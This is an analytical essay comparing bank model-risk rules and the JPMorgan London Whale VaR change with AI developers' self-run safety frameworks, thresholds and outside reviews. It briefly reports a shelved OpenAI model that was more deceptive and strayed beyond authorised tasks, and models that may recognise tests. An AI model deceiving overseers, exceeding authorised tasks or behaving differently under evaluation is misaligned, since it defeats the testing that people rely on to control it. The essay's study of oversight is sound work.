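The case for internal models is that a standard formula treats different risks as the same. Under the Basel II formula for internal models, a company loan with a 0.1% probability of default has a risk weight of 30%, and one with a 0.4% probability has a weight of 63%, assuming the lender would lose 45% of the loan in a default. A bank could reasonably call both companies investment grade, and the US proposal would then give both loans a weight of 65%. The bank would earn more interest on the riskier loan for the same amount of capital, as it could under the 1988 accord.

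A common formula could also lead banks into the same trades, as could the single shared model that the Basel Committee warned about. Internal models reduce this danger only if they differ from one another. When banks estimate risk from the same recent prices, their estimates can also rise together.

Critics expect banks to use whatever discretion the rules give them, and the evidence of bias in lending and trading models supports that view. The US proposal would end the use of internal models for lending but keep it for trading. This distinction is reasonable because trading models are much easier to check. But one of the studies that found bias was about trading, and JPMorgan's failure in 2012 was also in trading. Keeping trading models is easier to defend if banks face prompt consequences for failed tests, which the three-year transition would postpone, and if they cannot take the lower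 of two results.

### The reforms and the change of January 2012

None of these capital reforms would have applied to JPMorgan's new VaR model, because the bank did not use it to calculate capital. The 2026 proposal would still let banks introduce such a model without a regulator's approval.

Most of these tests would have come too late or missed the fault, even if regulators had required them for models used for internal limits. The CIO's VaR was already an average of the worst losses, so a switch to expected shortfall would not have exposed the error. At the rate calculated above, the new backtest would have disqualified the model at the end of June 2012, when the portfolio had already lost $5.8 billion.

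The profit-and-loss test would reject a model that halved every market move, but it might not have caught the CIO's spreadsheet error. The test checks how well a model values positions after the current day's moves, while the error was in the formula for past changes in rates, which the model used to simulate losses. The test would have caught the error only if the CIO had put the current day's moves through the same formula. It would also have relied on the traders' own prices, which were unreliable by March. Of all these tests, a full backtest on past data before approval would have had the best chance of stopping the change. JPMorgan's reviewers could have asked for one under the rules of the time.

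Stricter capital rules might still have helped indirectly. Much of the cut in RWA that the CIO planned in December 2011 was to come from changes to the CRM. With a standard formula for tranches, the office would have had much less to gain from arguing about methods. But if the formula gave credit for offsetting positions, the office would still have had a reason to add them instead of closing the old ones.

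### The replacement of SR 11-7

The 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, covered models used for internal limits. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Much of the new guidance's advice is similar, including the call for effective challenge.

The main difference is the new guidance's statement that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, as the OCC did over JPMorgan's VaR models in November 2012, but that action came after the losses. An examiner who found a bank ignoring the guidance before anything had gone wrong would have weaker grounds for acting than in 2011.

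The agencies also narrowed the guidance's scope. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets and leaves out generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies planned to ask for comments. The definition of a model now excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". The CIO's VaR model would still qualify because it used statistical theory. But its known error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and reviewers who read the exclusion too broadly might check the theory but not the formulas. The agencies also gave vendor models their own section. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the principles still apply when a vendor won't give a bank the information it needs to validate a model.

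A bank may now also use a model before validation is complete if it has an "urgent business need". It should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider controls, such as restrictions on its use. In January 2012 the CIO could have claimed such a need because the temporary limit was about to expire. A cautious bank might have run the new model alongside the old one and kept using the old model's figure for the limit. The guidance does not require this, nor does it call for a bank to reset a risk limit when it replaces the model used to measure the risk.

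## 2023 to 2026: AI developers set and score their own danger tests

US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. The companies that develop it mostly assess its dangers under policies they wrote themselves, known as safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first that September. By 2025, twelve developers had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

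### From a danger to a decision

The frameworks differ in detail, but developers go through much the same steps. For chemical and biological weapons, one of the dangers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they might look like this:

1. The developer names the danger, which is that a model helps someone make a weapon of a known type.
2. It sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
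3. It builds a test. Nobody can safely run the real thing, so the developer needs a substitute. It might ask people with that training to write a plan, half of them with the model's help.
4. It runs the test, and chooses how much time, software and how many attempts to allow.
5. It interprets the result and concludes whether the model has reached the threshold.
6. It chooses safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and protection against theft of the model.
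7. It decides whether to release the model, or to use it inside the company.

How a developer runs a test can change the result a great deal. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts scores 20% on a test that allows one attempt, but a user who makes ten independent attempts and can tell which ones worked has an 89% chance of getting a solution. In an October 2024 review, included in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

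Developers have even more discretion when they interpret the results. Suppose the plans in the weapons test score 25 out of 100 without the model and 60 with it. Anthropic's policy has no number for "significantly help", so someone has to judge whether that difference is significant. The company specified its tests in advance until 2024, but stopped because fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and because the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but a developer that chooses its tests as it goes may already have some idea of how its model will do on them.

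Tests also become less useful once a model passes nearly every task, because a stronger model gets about the same score. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. In the *Risk Report* (2026) itself, Anthropic listed another limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

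### Who decides

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months, and other staff criticise the draft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's "responsible scaling officer", then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, learn of the decision afterwards. The company's policy requires their approval only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway, though the board could replace the chief executive.

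Some checks on Anthropic come from its own staff. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse that decision, which on paper gives it a clearer right to stop a release than Anthropic's board has.

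Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has been less specific. Its 2025 documents left approval to internal governance bodies. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section, which the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called "thin". The article also criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

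Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public risk report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it concludes that a model is just below, the policy doesn't require a full outside review of that conclusion. Anthropic can still invite reviewers, as it did in 2026, and the Trust can demand a review. The commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not demanded one for the August report.

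### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | Split it into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
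| February 2026 | Set a new test: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Part of a complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | Specified that progress in AI abilities must double, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes | The threshold should catch progress that is likely to keep accelerating |

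Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective scale by 9. At double the rate, two years' progress happens in one, which multiplies effective scale by 81. Doubling researchers' output might not be enough, since they could still have to wait for computers or run out of good ideas.

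The July change concerned a different comparison, between the actual rate of progress and the rate without AI tools. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without the tools but stays normal with them. AI has then doubled the rate by this comparison, but the observed rate has not changed, so Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold.

The clarifications in April and July both made the threshold harder to reach as the company's models were getting closer to it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level research threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy no longer had an entry-level threshold. Under the old policy, crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to argue that its models were not pursuing dangerous goals of their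 own. Under the new policy, Anthropic expects to make a similar argument for models it relies on heavily, but does not guarantee that it will.

One defence of the July change is that counting every speed-up relative to a world without AI tools would require Anthropic to estimate a rate of progress that nobody can observe. The company also published the change and its reasons, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

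Other revisions followed failures to meet the old rules. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting round safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft would add little to it.

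Some changes added scrutiny. The February 2026 rewrite introduced the regular risk reports, and in April the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's largest policy change in February 2026 concerned what it would do if its safeguards were not ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The first version of the policy had included a promise to pause if necessary, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In the new policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to meet the industry standard.

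Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue, it argues, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic (2026), announcing the rewrite, also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show it has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

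The argument is plausible, but accepting it removes the promise in the situation where Anthropic would lose the most by keeping it. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It also has to judge its competitors' progress and safeguards, and it admits that it often has too little information to be sure.

OpenAI had added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025. The clause, discussed in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

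In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and finds it unconvincing. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The two companies made opposite choices about similar dangers, and no outside body was responsible for deciding between them.

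In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision brought a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, welcomed the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it pointed out that the framework did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so it was not much of a commitment.

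### A factor of just under two

METR (2026) had already judged in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of automated research. Anthropic had surveyed employees about their use of its models, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and its earlier research had found that people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

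In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without it.

METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

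The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. In November METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate unsurprising. If that range has a 90% chance of containing the true value for August, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on 1.97, the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is about 48%. A reader of the public report would probably have guessed a much lower chance.

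In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly crossed by then.

### What METR could see and publish

METR reviewed Anthropic's work several times in the autumn of 2026, under different terms. It was not paid to evaluate the model Claude Mythos 5.1, and it summarised that evaluation in September (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report and was written without the wider access that METR had for its work on research speed.

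| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Research speed, November | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |

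For the November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers are better off with this than with a company's private right to edit, because they can at least see where evidence is missing. But METR still depended on Anthropic for the evidence. The company could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

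In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) shortened this to about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate draws partly on an index of results from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only errors in the models' scores. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

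The figure could have been too high or too low. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. But the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend, which made a single jump a less likely explanation. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. By that estimate, if the rate of progress doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate.

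Staff put their own gains much higher. Their average estimate in informal polls was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run, and faster experiments do not guarantee better ideas.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Such secrecy can be defended on safety as well as commercial grounds, since publishing a method for faster progress would also help less careful companies. But METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *AI R&D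 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommended that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

In early November, Anthropic published a version of its S-1, the registration document it needed to sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had apparently already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

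On 10 November Anthropic amended the S-1 and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. Relying on expectations also let Anthropic accept the conclusion without conceding that its August figure had been wrong.

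Crossing the threshold does not stop development, and Anthropic would have to delay its models only under conditions that depend on its competitors. But it must now get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold. This is probably the most useful consequence for outsiders, because the review no longer depends on Anthropic inviting them. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and better tests of its safeguards at this level.

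### OpenAI's shelved model and dismissed researchers

On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI made the announcement even though it had not shown that Astra had the ability.

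Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

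This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can constrain its decisions, since OpenAI gave up a planned product in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because the reported failure concerned the model's behaviour rather than how much dangerous ability it had. It also doesn't show how often OpenAI's tests miss problems, which outsiders would not normally hear about. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

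On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

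Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have an outside evaluator and still restrict what employees tell it, and an employee can break such a restriction for good reasons. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction was reasonable or whether OpenAI would have enforced it over a less awkward subject. The three also wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, evaluators would lose a source of information that formal access agreements can't fully replace.

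### What the law requires

Three laws now govern how developers assess such risks: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | Publish | Report to the authorities | Admit an outside evaluator |
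|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, model reports and serious incidents | Usually, under the code |
| California | The framework, and a report on each new model | Serious safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No |
| New York | The framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |

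The EU code requires a developer to use independent evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searched early and found no one qualified. California does not require outside evaluators, but a developer must disclose how far it used them. It must also report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

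SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can therefore face a penalty for breaking a promise the law did not require. It may change its framework, and even weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers have also begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it said explains how its practices meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate document. A developer could argue that only the legal document is enforceable, and that it may depart from the voluntary one without a penalty.

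California protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the protection would not clearly cover an employee who took the same concern to METR.

All three laws let developers choose most of their own thresholds and tests. The European Commission has the strongest means of checking the results. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and restrict its sale, The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

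## Which lessons from the banks apply to AI developers

Several writers have proposed overseeing AI developers with different methods from finance, including capital rules, bank supervision, an industry body like the one that polices brokers, and the auditing of company accounts.

### What others would borrow from finance

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes rules for AI developers modeled on bank capital requirements. Just as a bank needs more capital when its risk-weighted assets rise, a developer would have to do more testing, undergo more audits and accept tighter restrictions when the measured risk of a model rises. The main measure of risk is the product of the computing power used to train the model, a score from 0 to 1 for how independently it can act, and another for how many systems and people it can reach.

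The scores give a developer the same kind of discretion that risk weights give a bank. Suppose training took 10²⁷ operations and an outsider scores the model 0.8 for independence and 0.6 for reach. Multiplying the three numbers gives 4.8 × 10²⁶. If the developer argues for 0.4 and 0.3, the result falls to a quarter of that, 1.2 × 10²⁶. Mehta expects developers to try this. The proposed remedies are scoring tables that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way, publishing both the developer's figure and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

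In *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a former investment-bank trader proposes that AI developers set aside part of their revenue as a reserve. The share would start at 1–3% for a narrow model with mostly verifiable outputs, rising to 20–35% or more for a powerful model whose reasoning nobody can check. A developer earning $10 billion from the powerful model would reserve at least $2 billion. A reader objected that banks hold capital against financial losses, while the worst dangers of AI are not financial. The trader agreed, but thought money was probably the only lever policymakers had. A reserve could make dangerous models less profitable, but it couldn't cover the harm from a catastrophe that killed many people.

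Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, favors supervision over formulas. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff and demand changes, and Wills thinks AI needs this flexibility because detailed rules would soon be outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a related argument for regulating a developer's procedures and activities as a whole, not just the properties of its models. The London Whale case supports this argument, because JPMorgan's failures went well beyond the mathematics of its new VaR model.

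Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a regulator for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under a government agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July 2026. According to Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported within days that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

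*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to examine confidential evidence and report whether a developer's safety claims are true, much as auditors check a company's accounts.

### The case for self-assessment

Developers can argue, as banks did in the 1990s, that nobody else knows as much about the risk. A developer has access to the model's internal workings, its training records, its unfinished versions and the people who built it. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, found that in January 2026 most outside assessors had little more access than the public and put in only a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams.

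Skilled staff are expensive. Thomas suggests a benchmark of about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, far above normal government pay. According to a Cato Institute commentary, existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the dangers of advanced models.

Developers are also faster than outsiders. OpenAI published its warning about Astra's hacking ability the day after reaching its conclusion. An outsider would probably have taken longer, having first to negotiate a contract and get access. Each outsider with access is one more person who could leak a model or a method for making a weapon.

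The bank record also contains evidence for self-assessment. JPMorgan's own central staff produced the CRM figures that rose as the CIO's portfolio grew. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* pointed out that supervisors can already reject models they don't believe, and that they learn about a bank's assumptions by reviewing its models. A supervisor who saw only the result of a standard formula would learn less.

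Boeing had the same advantages of access and skill, but employees' knowledge is of limited use if they can't act on it. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, under powers delegated by the US aviation regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

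The case for self-assessment is therefore stronger for running the tests than for interpreting the results. An expert needs the plans and the scoring rules, but not access to the model's internal workings, to judge whether a weapon plan that scores 60 out of 100 is significantly better than one that scores 25.

### Where the comparison fails

| | A large bank's trading | Catastrophic risk from AI |
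|---|---|---|
| Outcomes to check forecasts against | About 250 daily results a year | Very few |
| Unit | Money | None agreed |
| What absorbs an error | Capital | Nothing comparable |
| Who approves the method | A supervisor, if the model sets capital | The developer |

The most serious difference is that AI developers have few outcomes against which to check their estimates. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% if that estimate is right and 90.4% if the true figure is 1%, so ten such years would hardly help to tell the two apart. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists limited historical data among the obstacles to modelling these risks.

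*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* observes that measures such as VaR are widely accepted in finance, while experts do not agree on how to measure an AI model's safety. Even with an agreed measure, banks got different results in the Basel Committee's exercises, but the results were all in euros, so the Committee could see how much they differed.

Mehta adds that a developer's ability to do harm does not appear on an auditable balance sheet, and that no market continually reprices its risk. JPMorgan's counterparties helped expose that the CIO had valued its positions too favorably, but an AI developer has no such counterparties. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs out of capital, but nobody could carry out a similar rescue if a dangerous AI system spread.

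Mehta also worries that ratios borrowed from banking could give false assurance, because they would be estimates based on other estimates.

The difference over approval is smaller than it looks, because JPMorgan's new VaR model set only internal limits in January 2012, which put the bank in much the same position as an AI developer today. A law could also remove this difference, but not AI developers' lack of a history of catastrophes.

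Operational risk may be a better comparison for catastrophic AI risk than bank trading, because it also offers few losses to learn from. The Basel Committee abandoned internal models for operational risk. That precedent favours simple rules over more elaborate estimates of the chance of disaster.

### Run both tests, then reset the threshold

JPMorgan's reviewers did not compare the results of the old and new VaR models, and the bank did not reset the limit. An AI developer can avoid both mistakes without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe.

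Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test. The developer then writes a harder test and runs both tests on its last four models.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 35% | 19% |
| C | 45% | 26% |
| D, the newest | 60% | 35% |

If the threshold stays at 50%, model D goes from 10 points above it on the old test to 15 points below it on the new one, although the model has not changed. On the old test, 50% is a third of the way from C's score to D's. The same point on the new test is 29%, and if the threshold moved there, D would still need the stronger safeguards.

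Developers can easily repeat such comparisons if they keep their old models, but the old test must still separate strong models from weak ones. If every recent model scores 98% on it, the developer has to use earlier models or accept that it has waited too long. The two tests may also rank the models differently, which would mean that they measure different abilities and that there is no simple way to convert scores from one to the other. The developer would then need a new argument about which score is dangerous, and could keep applying the old threshold until an independent reviewer accepts it.

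Developers can use the same check when they change the wording of a threshold. When Anthropic dropped its threshold for automating entry-level research in February 2026, it could have published one last judgement under the old rule. In July, when it changed a threshold to exclude cases where AI only made up for a slowdown, it could have reported whether its models crossed the old and new versions.

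These two lessons carry over from banks to AI better than any others, because they concern changes in a measure rather than its accuracy. Banks have only partly learned them, since the 2026 US guidance on model risk calls for neither.

### Keep those who want a release away from the score

The analyst who built and ran the CIO's VaR model reported to the traders whose positions it limited. A developer would repeat this arrangement if the team launching a model also wrote and scored its danger tests. A separate safety team is an improvement, but its members may still benefit from the launch because, as *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk* points out, developers pay their safety researchers partly in company stock.

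Separating evaluators from the teams they evaluate can still help, even inside one company. JPMorgan also paid the central staff who calculated the CRM, but they didn't work for the CIO, and they defended a figure it disliked. This separation protects evaluators from pressure by a single product team, but protects them less when the chief executive wants the release. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) observed that developers did not seem to have anyone responsible for evaluating how well their risk management worked.

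Outside evaluators have a similar problem if the developer pays them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so an unwelcome audit put its consulting income at risk too. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes better evidence from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits. Auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they audited.

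The trial did not involve AI, but evaluators paid by AI developers have the same incentive to be lenient, and it may be stronger where a lenient judgement is harder to expose. Paying evaluators from a common pool would solve only part of the problem, because most of them also depend on the developer for access. Even an evaluator that takes no payment may hesitate to publish a finding that could lead the developer not to invite it back. A legal right of access would address that dependence more directly.

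### Disclose changes of method

In April 2012 JPMorgan published the CIO's VaR without mentioning that it had changed the VaR model. An AI developer that changes a test could publish what it changed, why, and how its latest model scored on the old and new versions of the test.

California already requires developers to publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks. But a developer can change a test without changing its framework, for example by allowing the model fewer attempts or giving it different software, and either change can lower the model's score. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department define which changes to a framework count as material, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The definition would be more useful if it covered changes to tests.

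AI developers would need to make such disclosures more often than banks. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that banks' model risk management largely assumes that a validated model stays stable until the next review. AI products can change within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

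Publishing everything would sometimes be unwise, because the details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. The developer could still announce that it had changed the method and how much the score had moved, and show the details only to an outside evaluator.

### Have several parties assess the same model

The Basel Committee gave banks identical portfolios and learned how much their models' results differed. Several evaluators could likewise test one AI model for the same ability. If their results varied widely, that would show that the results depended heavily on the evaluators' methods, but not which evaluator was right. If their results agreed, that would be reassuring only if the evaluators had worked independently.

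Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. But if half of each evaluator's risk comes from a shared cause, such as the developer giving all of them a weakened version of the model, all three miss it about 15% of the time, and adding more evaluators would hardly lower that figure.

Mehta measures testing effort by multiplying each evaluator's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access. The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for someone who can only send it requests. An independent evaluator who spends 500 hours with request-only access contributes 100 weighted hours, while the same hours with full access would count as 500. Mehta says the weights are placeholders, but the example shows why a long list of outside testers can be misleading.

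*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a developer get the same access as staff doing similar assessments. That would be a large change for some companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored 0% for outside validation of its risk models because it had promised to involve outsiders only "where appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, similarly describes outside assessments as a complement to internal work "in appropriate contexts".

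Even with good access, evaluators would still rely partly on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

### Add a simple backstop

The Basel output floor uses standard formulas to set a minimum for a bank's capital requirement, whatever the bank's own models estimate. A similar backstop for AI would need to use a quantity that the developer could not easily dispute.

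Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the usual candidate for the measure a backstop would use. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A backstop could require every model above a threshold like this to have strong protection against theft and misuse, even if the model passed all of its developer's tests.

Thomas concedes that compute measures the scale of training, not ability, and the gap between the two grows as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A compute threshold used as a backstop would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep covering models of the same ability. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions a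 power to raise the Act's compute threshold but none to lower it.

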